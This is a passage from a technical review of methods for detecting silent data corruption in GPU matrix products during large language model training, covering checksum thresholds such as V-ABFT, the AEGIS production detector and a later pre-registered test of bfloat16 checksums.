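The results from the same four GPUs also give one reason to doubt the value of checksums. If defects in matrix products mostly affect high-precision circuits, a checksum on bfloat16 products will seldom find an error, because those products are usually correct. Four GPUs are too few to show whether defects follow this pattern, and Lei and colleagues did trace one real fault in their training runs to a matrix product.

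### How much the result counts against checksums

The experiment shows that the k·u rule from linear algebra libraries does not reliably identify faulty machines in LLM training. In float32 it found one node in 15, and in bfloat16 its justification no longer holds. Real faults were also rarer, more irregular and often smaller than the ones researchers usually inject.

The result is much weaker evidence about checksums in general. Ma and colleagues tried one threshold, one check vector and one implementation, at a precision that the faulty workload did not use. Their setup could already compare a faulty node with a healthy one, so they could have counted the corrupted products in the checksum run and how many of them the check caught. Without those counts, the lack of alarms is consistent with all three explanations, and only one of them, that the errors were too small for the threshold, involves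 the checksum missing a wrong product.

As an alternative, Ma and colleagues proposed, but did not test, adding a spare copy of the model to the training run. At each step, the spare would repeat the work of one of the other copies and compare the gradients, which would also catch faults outside matrix products. In a run with 1,000 copies, one spare could check each copy only once every 1,000 steps, so it could easily miss a fault that comes in short bursts. A checksum takes little enough compute to run on every GPU at every step, but it must be able to tell errors from rounding in bfloat16. Ma and colleagues did not test, in either setting, the arrangement that Lei and colleagues later used, which multiplies in bfloat16 but takes the checksum from the float32 accumulators.

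## Thresholds for low-precision arithmetic, February 2026

Ma and colleagues showed that the k·u rule cannot set a detection threshold for bfloat16. In February 2026 Gao and colleagues published V-ABFT (V for variance), which uses one formula to set thresholds for bfloat16, float16, float32 and float64. For each row of the product, the formula estimates how large the terms of the checksum are, then multiplies the estimate by e_max, a constant for the relative rounding error of a particular chip and number format. Because the threshold is computed from the data, it needs no retuning when gradients grow or shrink during a run.

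### Splitting each row into a mean and a spread

A-ABFT, a 2014 method by Braun and colleagues, starts from the rounding error of a single inner product. To check a matrix, a program must bound the error in each of the two ways of computing the checksum and add the bounds. Gao and colleagues object that this ignores cancellation between the two errors, so they model the difference between the two checksums directly.

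Let a_p be the entries of one row of A, with p running from 1 to the contraction length k, and let b_pj be the entries of B, which has n columns. The row's checksum is the sum of all the products a_p·b_pj. Suppose rounding gives each product a relative error δ_pj of at most e_max. The verification difference is then the sum of a_p·b_pj·δ_pj over all p and j.

The next step is to write each entry as a mean plus a deviation. If μ_A is the mean of the row of A and μ_p the mean of row p of B, then a_p = μ_A + x_p and b_pj = μ_p + y_pj. Multiplying these out gives four parts:

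| Part | Product it contains | Largest or typical size, divided by e_max |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | μ_A·μ_p | n·\|μ_A\|·Σ\|μ_p\| |
| Random B | μ_A·y_pj | √(n·μ_A²·Σσ_p²) |
| Random A | x_p·μ_p | √(n²·σ_A²·Σμ_p²) |
| Interaction | x_p·y_pj | √n·σ_A·√(Σσ_p²) |

Here σ_A and σ_p are the standard deviations of the row of A and of row p of B, and the sums run over p. The bias term is a worst-case bound, which assumes that all the rounding errors have the same sign. The other three terms are given as standard deviations because they contain deviations of mixed sign, which partly cancel. The random A term has a factor of n² where the random B term has n, because each deviation x_p appears in all n columns and its contributions don't cancel across them.

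The threshold adds the parts, with a multiplier c on the random ones:

T = e_max·[n·|μ_A|·Σ|μ_p| + c·√(n·μ_A²·Σσ_p² + n²·σ_A²·Σμ_p²) + c·√n·σ_A·√(Σσ_p²)].

Setting c = 2.5 reproduces the thresholds that Gao and colleagues published. If the model were exact and the differences followed a normal distribution, about 1% of correct rows would exceed 2.5 standard deviations. In practice they don't, because the formula gives every product the largest relative error and uses a high estimate of the spread.

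The calculation takes little compute, because a program needs to calculate the sums over B only once per product, and then only the mean and spread of each row of A.

### Estimating the spread from the largest and smallest entries

V-ABFT does not calculate σ_A and σ_p exactly. It uses a bound that needs only the largest value M, the smallest value m and the mean μ of a row:

variance ≤ (M − μ)·(μ − m).

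The variance bound holds because every entry a lies between m and M, so (M − a)(a − m) is never negative. Expanding and rearranging gives a² ≤ (M + m)·a − M·m. Averaging over the row shows that the mean of a² is at most (M + m)·μ − M·m, and subtracting μ² shows that the variance is at most (M − μ)(μ − m).

This result is known as the Bhatia–Davis inequality. In their proof, Gao and colleagues make the stronger, false claim that the squared deviation of each entry stays below the bound. In the row 0, 0, 0, 1, the mean is 0.25 and the bound is 0.1875, but the squared deviation of the last entry is 0.75² = 0.5625. The variance equals the bound. The mistake does not affect the threshold, which uses only the variance.

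How loose the bound is depends on the data. For entries spread evenly between −1 and 1, it gives a standard deviation of 1, where the true one is 0.58. For a row of 4,096 normally distributed entries, it gives about 3.6 times the true value, and one extreme entry in a row of otherwise small ones has a similar effect. The bound saves little arithmetic, because calculating the exact variance would also take only one pass over the row. It adds a safety margin but makes the check less sensitive.

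### A worked example

In two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, every row has a maximum near 1, a minimum near −1 and a mean near 0, so the bound sets each σ to 1. The row means typically differ from zero by about 0.01, and this small offset matters because the formula multiplies it by large counts.

The bias term is about 430. The random A and random B terms together come to about 1,180, almost all of it from random A, and the interaction term is 2,048. Multiplying these last two figures by 2.5 gives about 2,960 and 5,120, which brings the total to about 8,500. Gao and colleagues recommend an e_max of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for float32 on a CPU, and multiplying the total by this value gives a threshold of 3.4 × 10⁻³.

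The paper's table lists 2.94 × 10⁻³ for this case. The formula gives that number if e_max is 3.46 × 10⁻⁷, the paper's value for float32 on an NVIDIA H100 GPU at this size. Substituting the GPU values also reproduces the table's thresholds for other sizes and for float64, so the published thresholds seem to use the GPU constants, although the paper describes this as a CPU test. The largest difference that rounding produced was about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, so either threshold is seven or eight times higher than it needs to be for this data.

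### The measured constant

Everything specific to the hardware sits in e_max, which Gao and colleagues measure. Their procedure is to generate matrices of positive numbers, multiply them 100,000 times at representative sizes, record the largest relative verification difference, and add 20%. Positive entries keep the checksum away from zero, where a relative difference would mean little. They recommend these values, with n for the matrix size:

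| Hardware | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon CPU | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | | |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | 5 × 10⁻⁹·√n + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻³ |
| Ascend 910B (Huawei's AI accelerator) | 2 × 10⁻⁶·√(n/1,024) | 1 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻³ |

In float32 on the two accelerators, e_max grows with the square root of the size, as expected if rounding errors have random signs. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* treats these errors as independent random variables and obtains bounds proportional to √n.

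In float16 and bfloat16, e_max is about twice the unit roundoff of the output format, whatever the size of the matrix, because the hardware adds up the products in float32 and rounds to the output format only once, at the end. For a contraction length of 4,096, the float32 additions contribute a relative error of roughly √4,096 × 2⁻²⁴, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding the result to bfloat16 can contribute 2⁻⁸, or 4 × 10⁻³, which is 1,024 times as much.

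Gao and colleagues' table gives a threshold of 8 × 10⁻³ for bfloat16 on the H100, but their description of the procedure gives 1 × 10⁻³. That description concerns formats that accumulate in float32 and store the output in float16, and 1 × 10⁻³ is twice the unit roundoff of float16. It is too low for outputs stored in bfloat16. For example, if the contraction length is 301 and every entry of A and B is 1, each element of C should be 301, but bfloat16 stores 300. The row sum is off by 0.33%, so a threshold of 0.1% raises a false alarm on correct hardware, while 0.8% does not. Their bfloat16 experiments match the higher value.

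The paper also writes the Ascend formula in two ways, once with the number of columns under the root and once with the contraction length. For a product with k = 4,096 and 256 columns, the two results differ by a factor of four. The float32 constants need the same care, because they depend on both the chip and its software. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* measured rounding noise on an H100 and found that it varied with the multiplication library. For one layer of Llama-2-7B, a hand-written kernel (the program that runs on the GPU) produced about eight times as much noise as NVIDIA's library did from the same inputs. V-ABFT's float32 thresholds are 7 to 20 times the measured difference, so an e_max calibrated on one kernel could raise false alarms on another. Khosla likewise warns against applying a noise level measured on one GPU model to other hardware.

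### Checking before the output is rounded

Nearly all the error in a low-precision product comes from the last rounding, so a program that checks the product before that rounding can use a float32 threshold for a bfloat16 multiplication. Gao and colleagues put e_max at about 10⁻⁶ for a check before rounding and 10⁻³ for a check after it, and so call the first about 1,000 times finer. For bfloat16 outputs, e_max after rounding is 8 × 10⁻³, so the ratio is closer to 8,000.

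For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrices used earlier to compare thresholds, with entries between −1 and 1, the bracketed term in the formula is about 17,000 and a typical element of C is about 21.

| | Check after rounding | Check before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| e_max | 8 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Threshold | 136 | 0.017 |
| Relative to a typical element | 6.4 times | 0.0008 times |

If the check comes after rounding, an element of 21.33 can drop to zero or change sign without raising an alarm. The check detects a flip in only five of the stored number's 16 bits, those where a flip multiplies the number by 16 or more. If the check comes before rounding, it detects a flip in the sign, any exponent bit or the top nine mantissa bits of the accumulator. A flip in any of the remaining 14 bits changes the element by less than 0.02, while rounding to bfloat16 can add an error of 0.06 on healthy hardware. These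 figures are calculated from the formula.

Storing the result in bfloat16 discards the bits that hold the small errors, so a better threshold can't recover sensitivity to them. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* traced the H100's instructions and confirmed that float16 and bfloat16 multiplications both write float32 partial sums.

The accumulators are hard to access. Gao and colleagues rely on a fused kernel, which multiplies the matrices and computes the checksum in the same program before storing the output, but the fastest kernels are often in closed libraries that users cannot modify. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* instead has the library output float32, checks that output, and then converts it to bfloat16. The paper estimates that the extra memory traffic adds 443/k of the multiplication's time on an H100, where k is the contraction length. That is 3% for k = 14,336, 11%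 for 4,096 and 58% for 768, so the approach suits large layers much better than small ones.

### Comparison with A-ABFT

To compare methods, Gao and colleagues divided each threshold by the verification difference that correct hardware actually produced. A ratio near 1 would mean that the threshold had almost no slack. They first reimplemented A-ABFT and got thresholds within 10% of the ones that Braun and colleagues had published. These are the ratios for square matrices of size 128 to 2,048:

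| Format and data | V-ABFT | A-ABFT |
|---|---|---|
| float64, entries from −1 to 1 | 7 to 15 | 159 to 164 |
| float32, entries from −1 to 1 | 7 to 20 | 321 to 633 |
| bfloat16, entries from 0 to 1 | 48 to 158 | 300 to 4,233 |

Two of the three comparisons overstate V-ABFT's advantage. A-ABFT's formula contains the factor 2⁻ᵗ, where t is the number of bits of precision. Gao and colleagues set t to 53 for float64, which counts the implied leading 1, but to 23 for float32, which leaves it out. With t = 24, A-ABFT's float32 thresholds would be half as large, and V-ABFT's advantage at size 2,048 would fall from 48 times to 24. For bfloat16, most of the gap comes from A-ABFT's formula assuming a rounding after every addition, which the hardware doesn't do. A version adjusted for float32 accumulation would have come much closer to V-ABFT.

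V-ABFT still has a clear advantage in float32 and float64. For the 4,096-by-4,096 float32 matrices, its threshold on an H100 would be about 0.0075, compared with 1.3 for A-ABFT and about 1,000 for the k·u rule. The earlier estimate of 0.005 for the actual rounding error in that example was probably too high, because the same method gives 0.0018 at size 2,048, where Gao and colleagues measured 0.00044.

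As matrices get larger, the ratio of V-ABFT's threshold to the measured difference rises from 48 to 158 in bfloat16, because the rounding errors of more elements average out while e_max stays fixed. In float64 it falls from 15 to 7, because the measured difference grows as the 1.5th power of the size and the threshold grows more slowly. On the H100, the √n term in e_max eventually makes the threshold grow at the same rate, and extrapolating the formula gives a ratio of between 4 and 5 for very large matrices. The constant that Gao and colleagues recommend for float32 on CPUs has no such term, so if the trend in their float32 measurements continued, correct products would start to trigger alarms at a size of around 120,000.

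### False alarms

V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting, with four kinds of random data in bfloat16, float16 and float32. A-ABFT also raised none, so V-ABFT's advantage is in the errors it can detect.

Zero alarms in 100,000 trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 in 100,000. In the earlier example of 16,000 GPUs, that rate would allow nearly 500 false alarms in every training step. The real rate is probably far lower because the thresholds have so much slack, but the trials alone can't establish that. The procedure for e_max has the same weakness, because the largest value in a sample plus 20% doesn't correspond to any particular false-alarm rate.

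In smaller tests on real models, Gao and colleagues checked 111 weight matrices from LLaMA-7B, 5,379 multiplications in GPT-2, and 5,937 sampled multiplications during 50 epochs of fine-tuning the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and none raised an alarm. These tests matter because the formula treats deviations from the mean as random, and trained weights and activations have structure that random matrices lack. The fine-tuning run is the closest of the three to LLM training, but ViT-B/32's matrices are much smaller than an LLM's, and its gradients may behave differently.

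### Which flipped bits the check detects

Gao and colleagues injected single bit flips into the exponents of bfloat16 numbers. The first column of results below is for a 128-by-1,024 matrix multiplied by a 1,024-by-256 matrix, about the size of the tiles into which the Ascend chip divides a large multiplication. The other two columns are for larger products. All the matrix entries come from a normal distribution with mean near 0 and standard deviation 1. Bit 7 is the lowest exponent bit and bit 14 the highest, and a dash means they give no figure for that combination.

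| Bit | 128 × 1,024 × 256 | 128 × 4,096 × 256 | 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01% | – | – |
| 8 | 36.7% | – | – |
| 9 | 73.5% | 39.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.4% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 to 14 | 100% | – | – |

Detection rates depend on the data as well as on which bit is corrupted. For normally distributed entries cut off at −1 and 1, the checksum detected 99.4% of errors in bit 9 on the small product and 67.5% on the largest.

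Detection of bit 9 flips drops from 73% to 40% and then to 0%, and the two drops have separate causes. A flip in this bit multiplies an element by 16 if the bit was 0 and divides it by 16 if the bit was 1. In bfloat16, the bit is 0 for elements between 2 and 32 and 1 for elements between 32 and 512. With a contraction length of 1,024, a typical element is about 32, and most elements lie in the lower range, where the flip causes a large change. With a contraction length of 4,096, a typical element is about 64, and most flips only shrink the element. The drop to 40% is due more to this change in the bit's usual value than to rounding.

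The fall to 0% comes from the threshold. Going from 256 to 4,096 columns gives the row sum 16 times as many terms, and the formula then gives a threshold of about 1,400. A flip of bit 9 can add at most 15 × 32 = 480 to an element in the lower range, so no such flip reaches the threshold. Checking each tile separately, as Gao and colleagues do on the Ascend chip, avoids this problem.

These rates are for a check after rounding. For the smallest of these products, a check before rounding would have a threshold of about 0.02, and a flip in any exponent bit of a typical element would cause an error more than 1,000 times that size.

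The experiment covers only single-bit flips in the finished output, and the published rates leave out the sign and mantissa bits. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* instead altered live accumulators partway through a multiplication on an H100, using a tool that modifies GPU instructions as they run. A flip early in the sum changes a partial total that is still small, and the error stays the same size as later additions make the element larger. The smallest errors were 2% to 9% of a typical element, smaller than a flip in an exponent bit of the finished output can produce. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, an error of 2% is about 0.4, which is over 300 times too small for the check after rounding to detect but 25 times the threshold of the check before rounding.

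### Cost on the Ascend chip

Gao and colleagues built V-ABFT into a fault-tolerant matrix multiplication for the Ascend 910B. The complete scheme slowed multiplication by 11.98% on average. Calculating the thresholds accounted for less than 2 percentage points of that, a small share, as with A-ABFT, and most of the slowdown came from computing the checksums. They put the compute needed to do the multiplication twice and compare the results at more than 200%. An overhead of 12% on every matrix product is still high for a training run that occupies thousands of accelerators for months.

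## Checksums in production training on 10,000 GPUs, 2026

In July 2026, at the systems conference OSDI, Lei and colleagues described AEGIS, a detector that ByteDance had run on its LLM training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS found 18 incidents of corruption and slowed jobs of around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. A year earlier, Ma and colleagues' checksum had raised frequent alarms on only one of 15 faulty machines.

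No other public account of checksums in production training is as detailed. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) mentions corruption checks during idle phases of a run on tens of thousands of accelerators, but doesn't report what they caught. *Feature Value Detection*, a guide for Huawei's training framework MindSpore, describes a checksum for bfloat16 matrix products that starts only after several abnormal gradients (three by default). It gives no results from real training runs.

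### How real faults behaved

None of the faults Lei and colleagues studied appeared every time. On one faulty GPU they ran nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, 50 times with identical settings, and the loss diverged in one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times, which produced three distinct wrong results. They estimate the error rate at 2 × 10⁻⁹. This must be per some unit smaller than a whole multiplication, because even three wrong multiplications in 920,000 would be a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

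The faults also depended on the input values. When the team scaled the inputs of that product by various factors, the GPU made errors only in certain ranges of values. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a machine that corrupted a large run had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, where activations were smaller. A test suite with fixed inputs can therefore pass a GPU that makes errors in training.

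Rebooting does not fix these recurring faults. One GPU with a memory fault passed all the offline tests after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later and AEGIS detected it. New faults also develop as hardware ages. Zheng and colleagues found only 25% of their confirmed cases in tests before deployment, while 40% emerged after about a year of use.

### Raising suspicion first, confirming it later

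An intermittent fault is hard to find with an offline test, but easy to confirm once a program knows which multiplication to repeat. The second attempt will almost certainly give the correct result, which differs from the wrong one that the GPU stored. AEGIS uses this in two stages:

1. As soon as the GPU finishes a protected computation, an inline check looks for signs of an error. If it finds any, it saves the few numbers needed to repeat the suspicious part and puts a task in a queue.
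2. Later, the GPU repeats that part and compares the two results bit for bit. If they match, AEGIS drops the alarm. If any bit differs, it reports a fault, so that engineers can remove the GPU and restart training from the last checkpoint.

The second stage runs mostly while the GPU would otherwise be idle. Large training runs often place successive layers on different GPUs, and each GPU spends part of every step waiting for data from its neighbours. AEGIS runs the queued tasks during these waits and reserves a short period at the end of each step for any that remain.

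For matrix products, the inline check is a one-sided checksum with a vector of ones, computed from the float32 accumulators. Lei and colleagues tested the use of accumulators by flipping single bits of the bfloat16 input A during multiplications on a healthy machine. The effect of a flip was lost among rounding differences in checksums of the bfloat16 outputs, but stood out clearly in checksums of the accumulators.

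With replay, the detection threshold only selects which results to recheck. False alarms no longer have to be extremely rare, because each one triggers only one replay.

That replay takes very little compute, because AEGIS repeats only one row of a forward product, which is 1/8,192 of the arithmetic when there are 8,192 tokens. If each GPU checked 1,000 such products per step and 1% of them raised false alarms, it would repeat ten rows, or about 0.1% of the arithmetic in a single product. Across 16,000 GPUs, this would be 160,000 false alarms per step, and none of them would interrupt training. In the training of *Gemini 2.5*, by contrast, each suspected corruption meant repeating a whole step.

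### What AEGIS saves for the replay

AEGIS uses different checks for the three products of a linear layer because the inputs to a matrix product may no longer be in memory when the replay starts, and GPUs in LLM training have little memory to spare for copies.

The second factor in the forward product XW and the input-gradient product G_Y Wᵀ holds the weights, which stay in memory anyway. A row check finds the row with the largest verification difference, and AEGIS saves that row of the first factor and the same row of the output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two rows take 16 kilobytes in bfloat16.

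In the weight-gradient product XᵀG_Y, both factors are temporary. Repeating one row would require all of G_Y, which is 67 megabytes for 8,192 tokens. AEGIS therefore also checks the column sums and finds the worst column. It saves one row of Xᵀ, one column of G_Y and the output element where they cross, about 33 kilobytes in total, and the replay is a single dot product.

This shortcut can dismiss a real fault that affects several elements. Suppose the element in row 1, column 1 is wrong by 10, and the elements in rows 2 and 3 of column 2 are each wrong by 6. The worst row is row 1 and the worst column is column 2, but the element where they cross is correct. The replay would match, so AEGIS would drop the alarm.

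### A threshold that adjusts during training

AEGIS keeps a running threshold based on past verification differences, rather than calculating it from the matrices as V-ABFT does. These differences are fairly stable because they follow the size of the activations, which changes slowly during training. When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS queues a replay and raises the threshold, for example by doubling it. If no alarm follows within a set number of checks, it lowers the threshold again, for example by halving it, until it returns to its baseline.

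Doubling the tolerance limits the number of replays when rounding errors suddenly grow. If they become 100 times larger than the tolerance, seven doublings are enough to stop the alarms. A faulty GPU's alarms also raise its tolerance, so errors of a constant size would soon stop triggering them. But each earlier alarm leads to a replay, and one mismatch is enough to identify the GPU.

Some corrupted products may still never be replayed, so AEGIS also compares GPUs with one another. In data-parallel training, several GPUs run the same operation on different data, so their verification differences should be similar. At the end of each step, AEGIS finds the 90th percentile of these differences for each operation. If one GPU's difference exceeds it by a very large factor, such as a million, AEGIS issues a warning without a replay.

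A factor of a million is too large for these warnings to catch tiny deviations, which is the purpose Lei and colleagues give for them. Rounding causes a difference of roughly 0.001 for the 4,096-by-4,096 random float32 matrices in the earlier comparison of thresholds. A million times that is about 1,000, which is the k·u threshold that let through errors 50 times the size of a typical element.

In production, AEGIS runs checksums on only a random sample of operations, at a rate that keeps the total slowdown within a set budget. The paper does not report this rate. If each check added as much overhead in production as in the team's tests, the 0.86% slowdown would imply that AEGIS checked at most about 37% of the products.

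Sampling mostly delays the detection of a recurring fault rather than preventing it. If AEGIS checks 10% of products, a fault has a 90% chance of escaping detection once, but only about a 10% chance of escaping 22 times in a row. Wrong results continue to enter the model until a check catches the fault.

### One identity for the attention gradient

Attention needs a different check because its matrix products run inside a single kernel. The usual kernel comes from *FlashAttention* (2022), which avoids storing the two largest matrices, the scores S = QKᵀ and the softmax weights P. For 8,192 tokens, each has 67 million elements per attention head. The kernel computes them in blocks and discards each block after use. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* notes that S therefore cannot be checked after the kernel finishes.

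Lei and colleagues found a relation that uses only matrices the kernel does store. The attention output is O = PV. If dO and dV are the gradients of the loss with respect to O and V, the chain rule gives

dV = Pᵀ dO.

Multiplying on the left by a row of ones, 1ᵀ, adds up the rows of dV:

1ᵀ dV = (1ᵀ Pᵀ) dO = (P1)ᵀ dO.

P1 is the column of row sums of P. Softmax makes each row of P sum to 1, so P1 = 1 and

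1ᵀ dV = 1ᵀ dO.

The column sums of the two gradients must therefore be equal. For example, let P have rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and let dO have rows (2, 1) and (4, 8). Then dV has rows (3, 3) and (3, 6), and the columns of both dV and dO sum to 6 and 9.

The check also covers part of the forward pass. For each row of S, FlashAttention saves the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, which the backward pass uses to recompute P. If a fault in the forward pass doubles that sum for the second row, the recomputed row is (0.125, 0.375), which adds up to 0.5. The columns of dV then sum to 4 and 5 instead of 6 and 9.

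Whether a fault breaks the identity depends on where it occurs:

| Location of the fault | Effect on the check |
|---|---|
| Scores or softmax, in the forward pass | Fails, because the saved sum does not match the recomputed scores |
| Scores or softmax, when recomputed in the backward pass | Fails, for the same reason |
| The product Pᵀ dO | Fails, unless the errors cancel |
| Q or K, before the forward pass | Passes, because both passes use the same wrong values |
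| The product PV | Passes, because O is not part of the identity |
| dO, before the backward pass | Passes, because both sides contain the same error |
| The gradients of Q and K | Passes, because they are not part of the identity |

This coverage is narrower than Lei and colleagues suggest when they write that the identity verifies attention without checking each internal product. Small errors can also go undetected, because a wrong score that contributes almost nothing to its row's sum hardly changes P, and an error in a row with a small gradient hardly changes the total.

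Rounding limits the check further. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how FlashAttention-3, a later version of the kernel, rounds P to bfloat16 before multiplying it by dO. Three equal weights in a row then each become 0.33398, and the row adds up to 1.00195 instead of 1. Summing dV in the float32 accumulators does not remove this error, because the rounding happens before the multiplication. The attention check therefore needs a higher threshold than the check on ordinary products.

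The identity also fails if training uses dropout on the attention weights, which sets some of them to zero at random and scales up the rest. The rows then sum to 1 only on average.

An alarm from this check is also harder to confirm, because the replay would have to repeat the entire backward kernel. That requires saving Q, K, dO and the row statistics.

### Comparing values that training computes twice

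AEGIS's other main method compares two computations of the same values and needs no threshold. To save memory, training programs often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. On healthy hardware with deterministic kernels, the two versions are identical to the last bit, so any difference means an error. AEGIS also compares the two versions of S that FlashAttention computes.

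AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint so that it doesn't have to store both. It computes the fingerprint by combining all the elements with XOR, an operation that compares bits. If a sequence of operations runs twice, AEGIS fingerprints only the final output, because an error in an earlier operation usually changes everything after it.

The XOR fingerprint also misses some errors. It ignores element order, so swapping two elements leaves it unchanged. If a fault flips the same bit in two elements, the changes cancel. A later operation can also mask an error in an earlier one, so the final fingerprints match even though the wrong intermediate value may go into a weight gradient.

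Fingerprints can detect errors outside matrix products, such as the normalisation fault. Because the saved value changed between the forward and backward passes, they also found the memory fault that the GPU's error correction had missed. But they cannot check most gradient calculations, because these run only once, and they have few values to compare in training runs that recompute little.

### Results from 35 million GPU-hours

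The 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss, and the other 15 would have gone unnoticed. At this rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

Fingerprints found 12 incidents, and checksums found six. The six include outlier warnings about GPUs that the team later confirmed to be faulty, so fewer than six may have come from a checksum followed by a replay. These counts do not show which method is more sensitive, because AEGIS sampled checksums sparingly and fingerprints cover more kinds of operations. All confirmed checksum detections came from float32 accumulators. Checksums of bfloat16 outputs never located a fault during the deployment.

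As the team removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. The removals plausibly explain the decline, but the numbers are small and the team had no comparison group. The late failures in Zheng and colleagues' data also suggest that a cluster would not stay free of faults.

Lei and colleagues then tested eight machines that had previously corrupted data. They ran a training job ten times on each, and AEGIS detected all eight. The GPU vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. Three of the machines had faults in matrix multiplication, three in FlashAttention, one in normalisation and one in memory. Every method, including the vendor's tests, detected the same matrix multiplication fault, while two machines were each detected by only one method.

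The comparison is biased towards AEGIS because all eight machines had passed the vendor's stress tests before they entered the training cluster, which excluded the faults that those tests find most easily. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a recall of about 70% for vendor diagnostics from an earlier ByteDance paper, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). AEGIS's score may also be inflated if AEGIS first identified some of the machines as faulty. The comparison shows that AEGIS can find faults that the vendor's tests miss, but not what share of all faults it finds.

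### A faulty matrix unit

One of the eight machines had a fault that a bfloat16 checksum should be able to detect. Its GPU produced a 768-by-2,048 output with errors at regular intervals along both axes, mostly in runs of four neighbouring elements.

The regular pattern suggested that one part of the chip was responsible. The team added an instruction to record which execution unit computed each wrong element, and every one came from unit 94. That unit made errors only when its matrix core multiplied bfloat16 inputs and accumulated in float32. Its vector cores, which handle general arithmetic, gave correct results for the same inputs.

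This is a counterexample to the pattern in Zheng and colleagues' study, where all four GPUs with matrix multiplication faults computed bfloat16 products correctly. Defects in the low-precision matrix units do occur, but the two studies together are too small to show how common they are.

The errors also differ in pattern from the single wrong element that the 1984 method was designed to repair. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU and also found regularly spaced errors. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. AEGIS avoids having to repair the errors by removing the GPU and returning to a checkpoint.

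### Overhead, and the gain from float32 checksums

Lei and colleagues measured how much full checking slowed training on two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. The models had 70 billion and 268 billion parameters and ran on 128 to 1,024 GPUs. Fingerprints and row checks on every product slowed training by 1.61% on average and 2.1% at most, but did not fully cover the weight gradients. Adding column checks to cover them raised the average slowdown to 2.35% and the maximum to 2.6%. The slowdown did not grow with the number of GPUs.

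These percentages are much lower than the 12% that Gao and colleagues reported, partly because AEGIS's figures are for a whole training step, including operations that have no checksum, while Gao and colleagues timed only the matrix multiplication. AEGIS also avoids calculating a threshold from each matrix.

To measure the benefit of the accumulators, the team recorded verification differences during 500 training steps without injected faults and took the median float32 difference for each operation. They then added errors to randomly chosen elements, scaled relative to that median:

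| Injected error, relative to the median float32 difference | Detected from bfloat16 outputs | Detected from float32 accumulators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the bfloat16 outputs to detect them at the same rate as checksums taken before rounding. Gao and colleagues' constants imply a similar factor of 8,000, so two independent experiments support taking the checksum before rounding.

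The 80% in the first row is surprising, because an error one-tenth the size of ordinary rounding should be indistinguishable from it. Rounding differences may vary so widely within an operation that a tenth of the median is still large for many individual products. Alternatively, the threshold may have been so low that AEGIS replayed many correct products. Lei and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate for this experiment, which would help to decide between these explanations.

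### What AEGIS can miss

The replay works only if healthy hardware always returns the same bits, which GPU software does not guarantee by default. A replay of one row must also add its terms in the same order as the original product of thousands of rows. Zheng and colleagues made ByteDance's training deterministic by turning off automatic kernel selection, fixing the order of additions and communication, and rewriting some kernels. Step time changed by less than 0.01%, so the main burden is engineering work.

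Software bugs can also break determinism, so checking for it can catch them too. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training program had written data outside its allotted memory. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence of an error, but engineers still need to find out whether the hardware caused it.

A GPU that makes exactly the same error twice will pass both the replay and the fingerprint comparison. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* reports the same weakness in its own method, which also recomputes on the same device. Lei and colleagues saw only intermittent faults, but a detector that relies on differences between repeated runs would have missed errors that repeat exactly. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that gave a wrong result in every replay, although the wrong results may have differed from one replay to the next.

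To look for faults that AEGIS missed, the team periodically repeated whole training jobs to check that the losses matched, and investigated unexpected crashes and NaN values. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was outside the main transformer layers, where AEGIS had no checks. The true number of misses could be higher, because repeating a job can fail to expose an intermittent fault. On the GPU that corrupted one nanoGPT run in 50, a single repeat would have had a 98% chance of finding nothing.

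Some warnings also remain unexplained. The comparison across GPUs produced 21 of them, of which 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from a single GPU over the course of a month, and offline tests never reproduced its fault. Three came from different GPUs during the early warm-up phase of training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. (The paper does not account for the last one.)

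Lei and colleagues do not report how many checksum alarms the replays dismissed. Their deployment shows that the overhead from false alarms was tolerable, but not how often rounding alone exceeded the threshold.

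## A threshold with a measured false-alarm rate, and the errors it misses

The AEGIS deployment did not establish a false-alarm rate. In October 2026 Khosla estimated one for a simpler detector, a one-sided checksum of stored bfloat16 outputs without replay. Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random matrices, recorded the verification differences, and set the threshold just beyond them rather than deriving it from rounding theory. The matrices were 4,096 by 4,096 with entries between −1 and 1, so the figures from the earlier comparison of thresholds apply here too.

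Before collecting any data, Khosla published a pass mark in the project's code repository. The detector had to catch at least 90% of flipped exponent bits while raising fewer than one false alarm per million products. It caught 76% of the flipped bits.

### Scaling the difference, one row at a time

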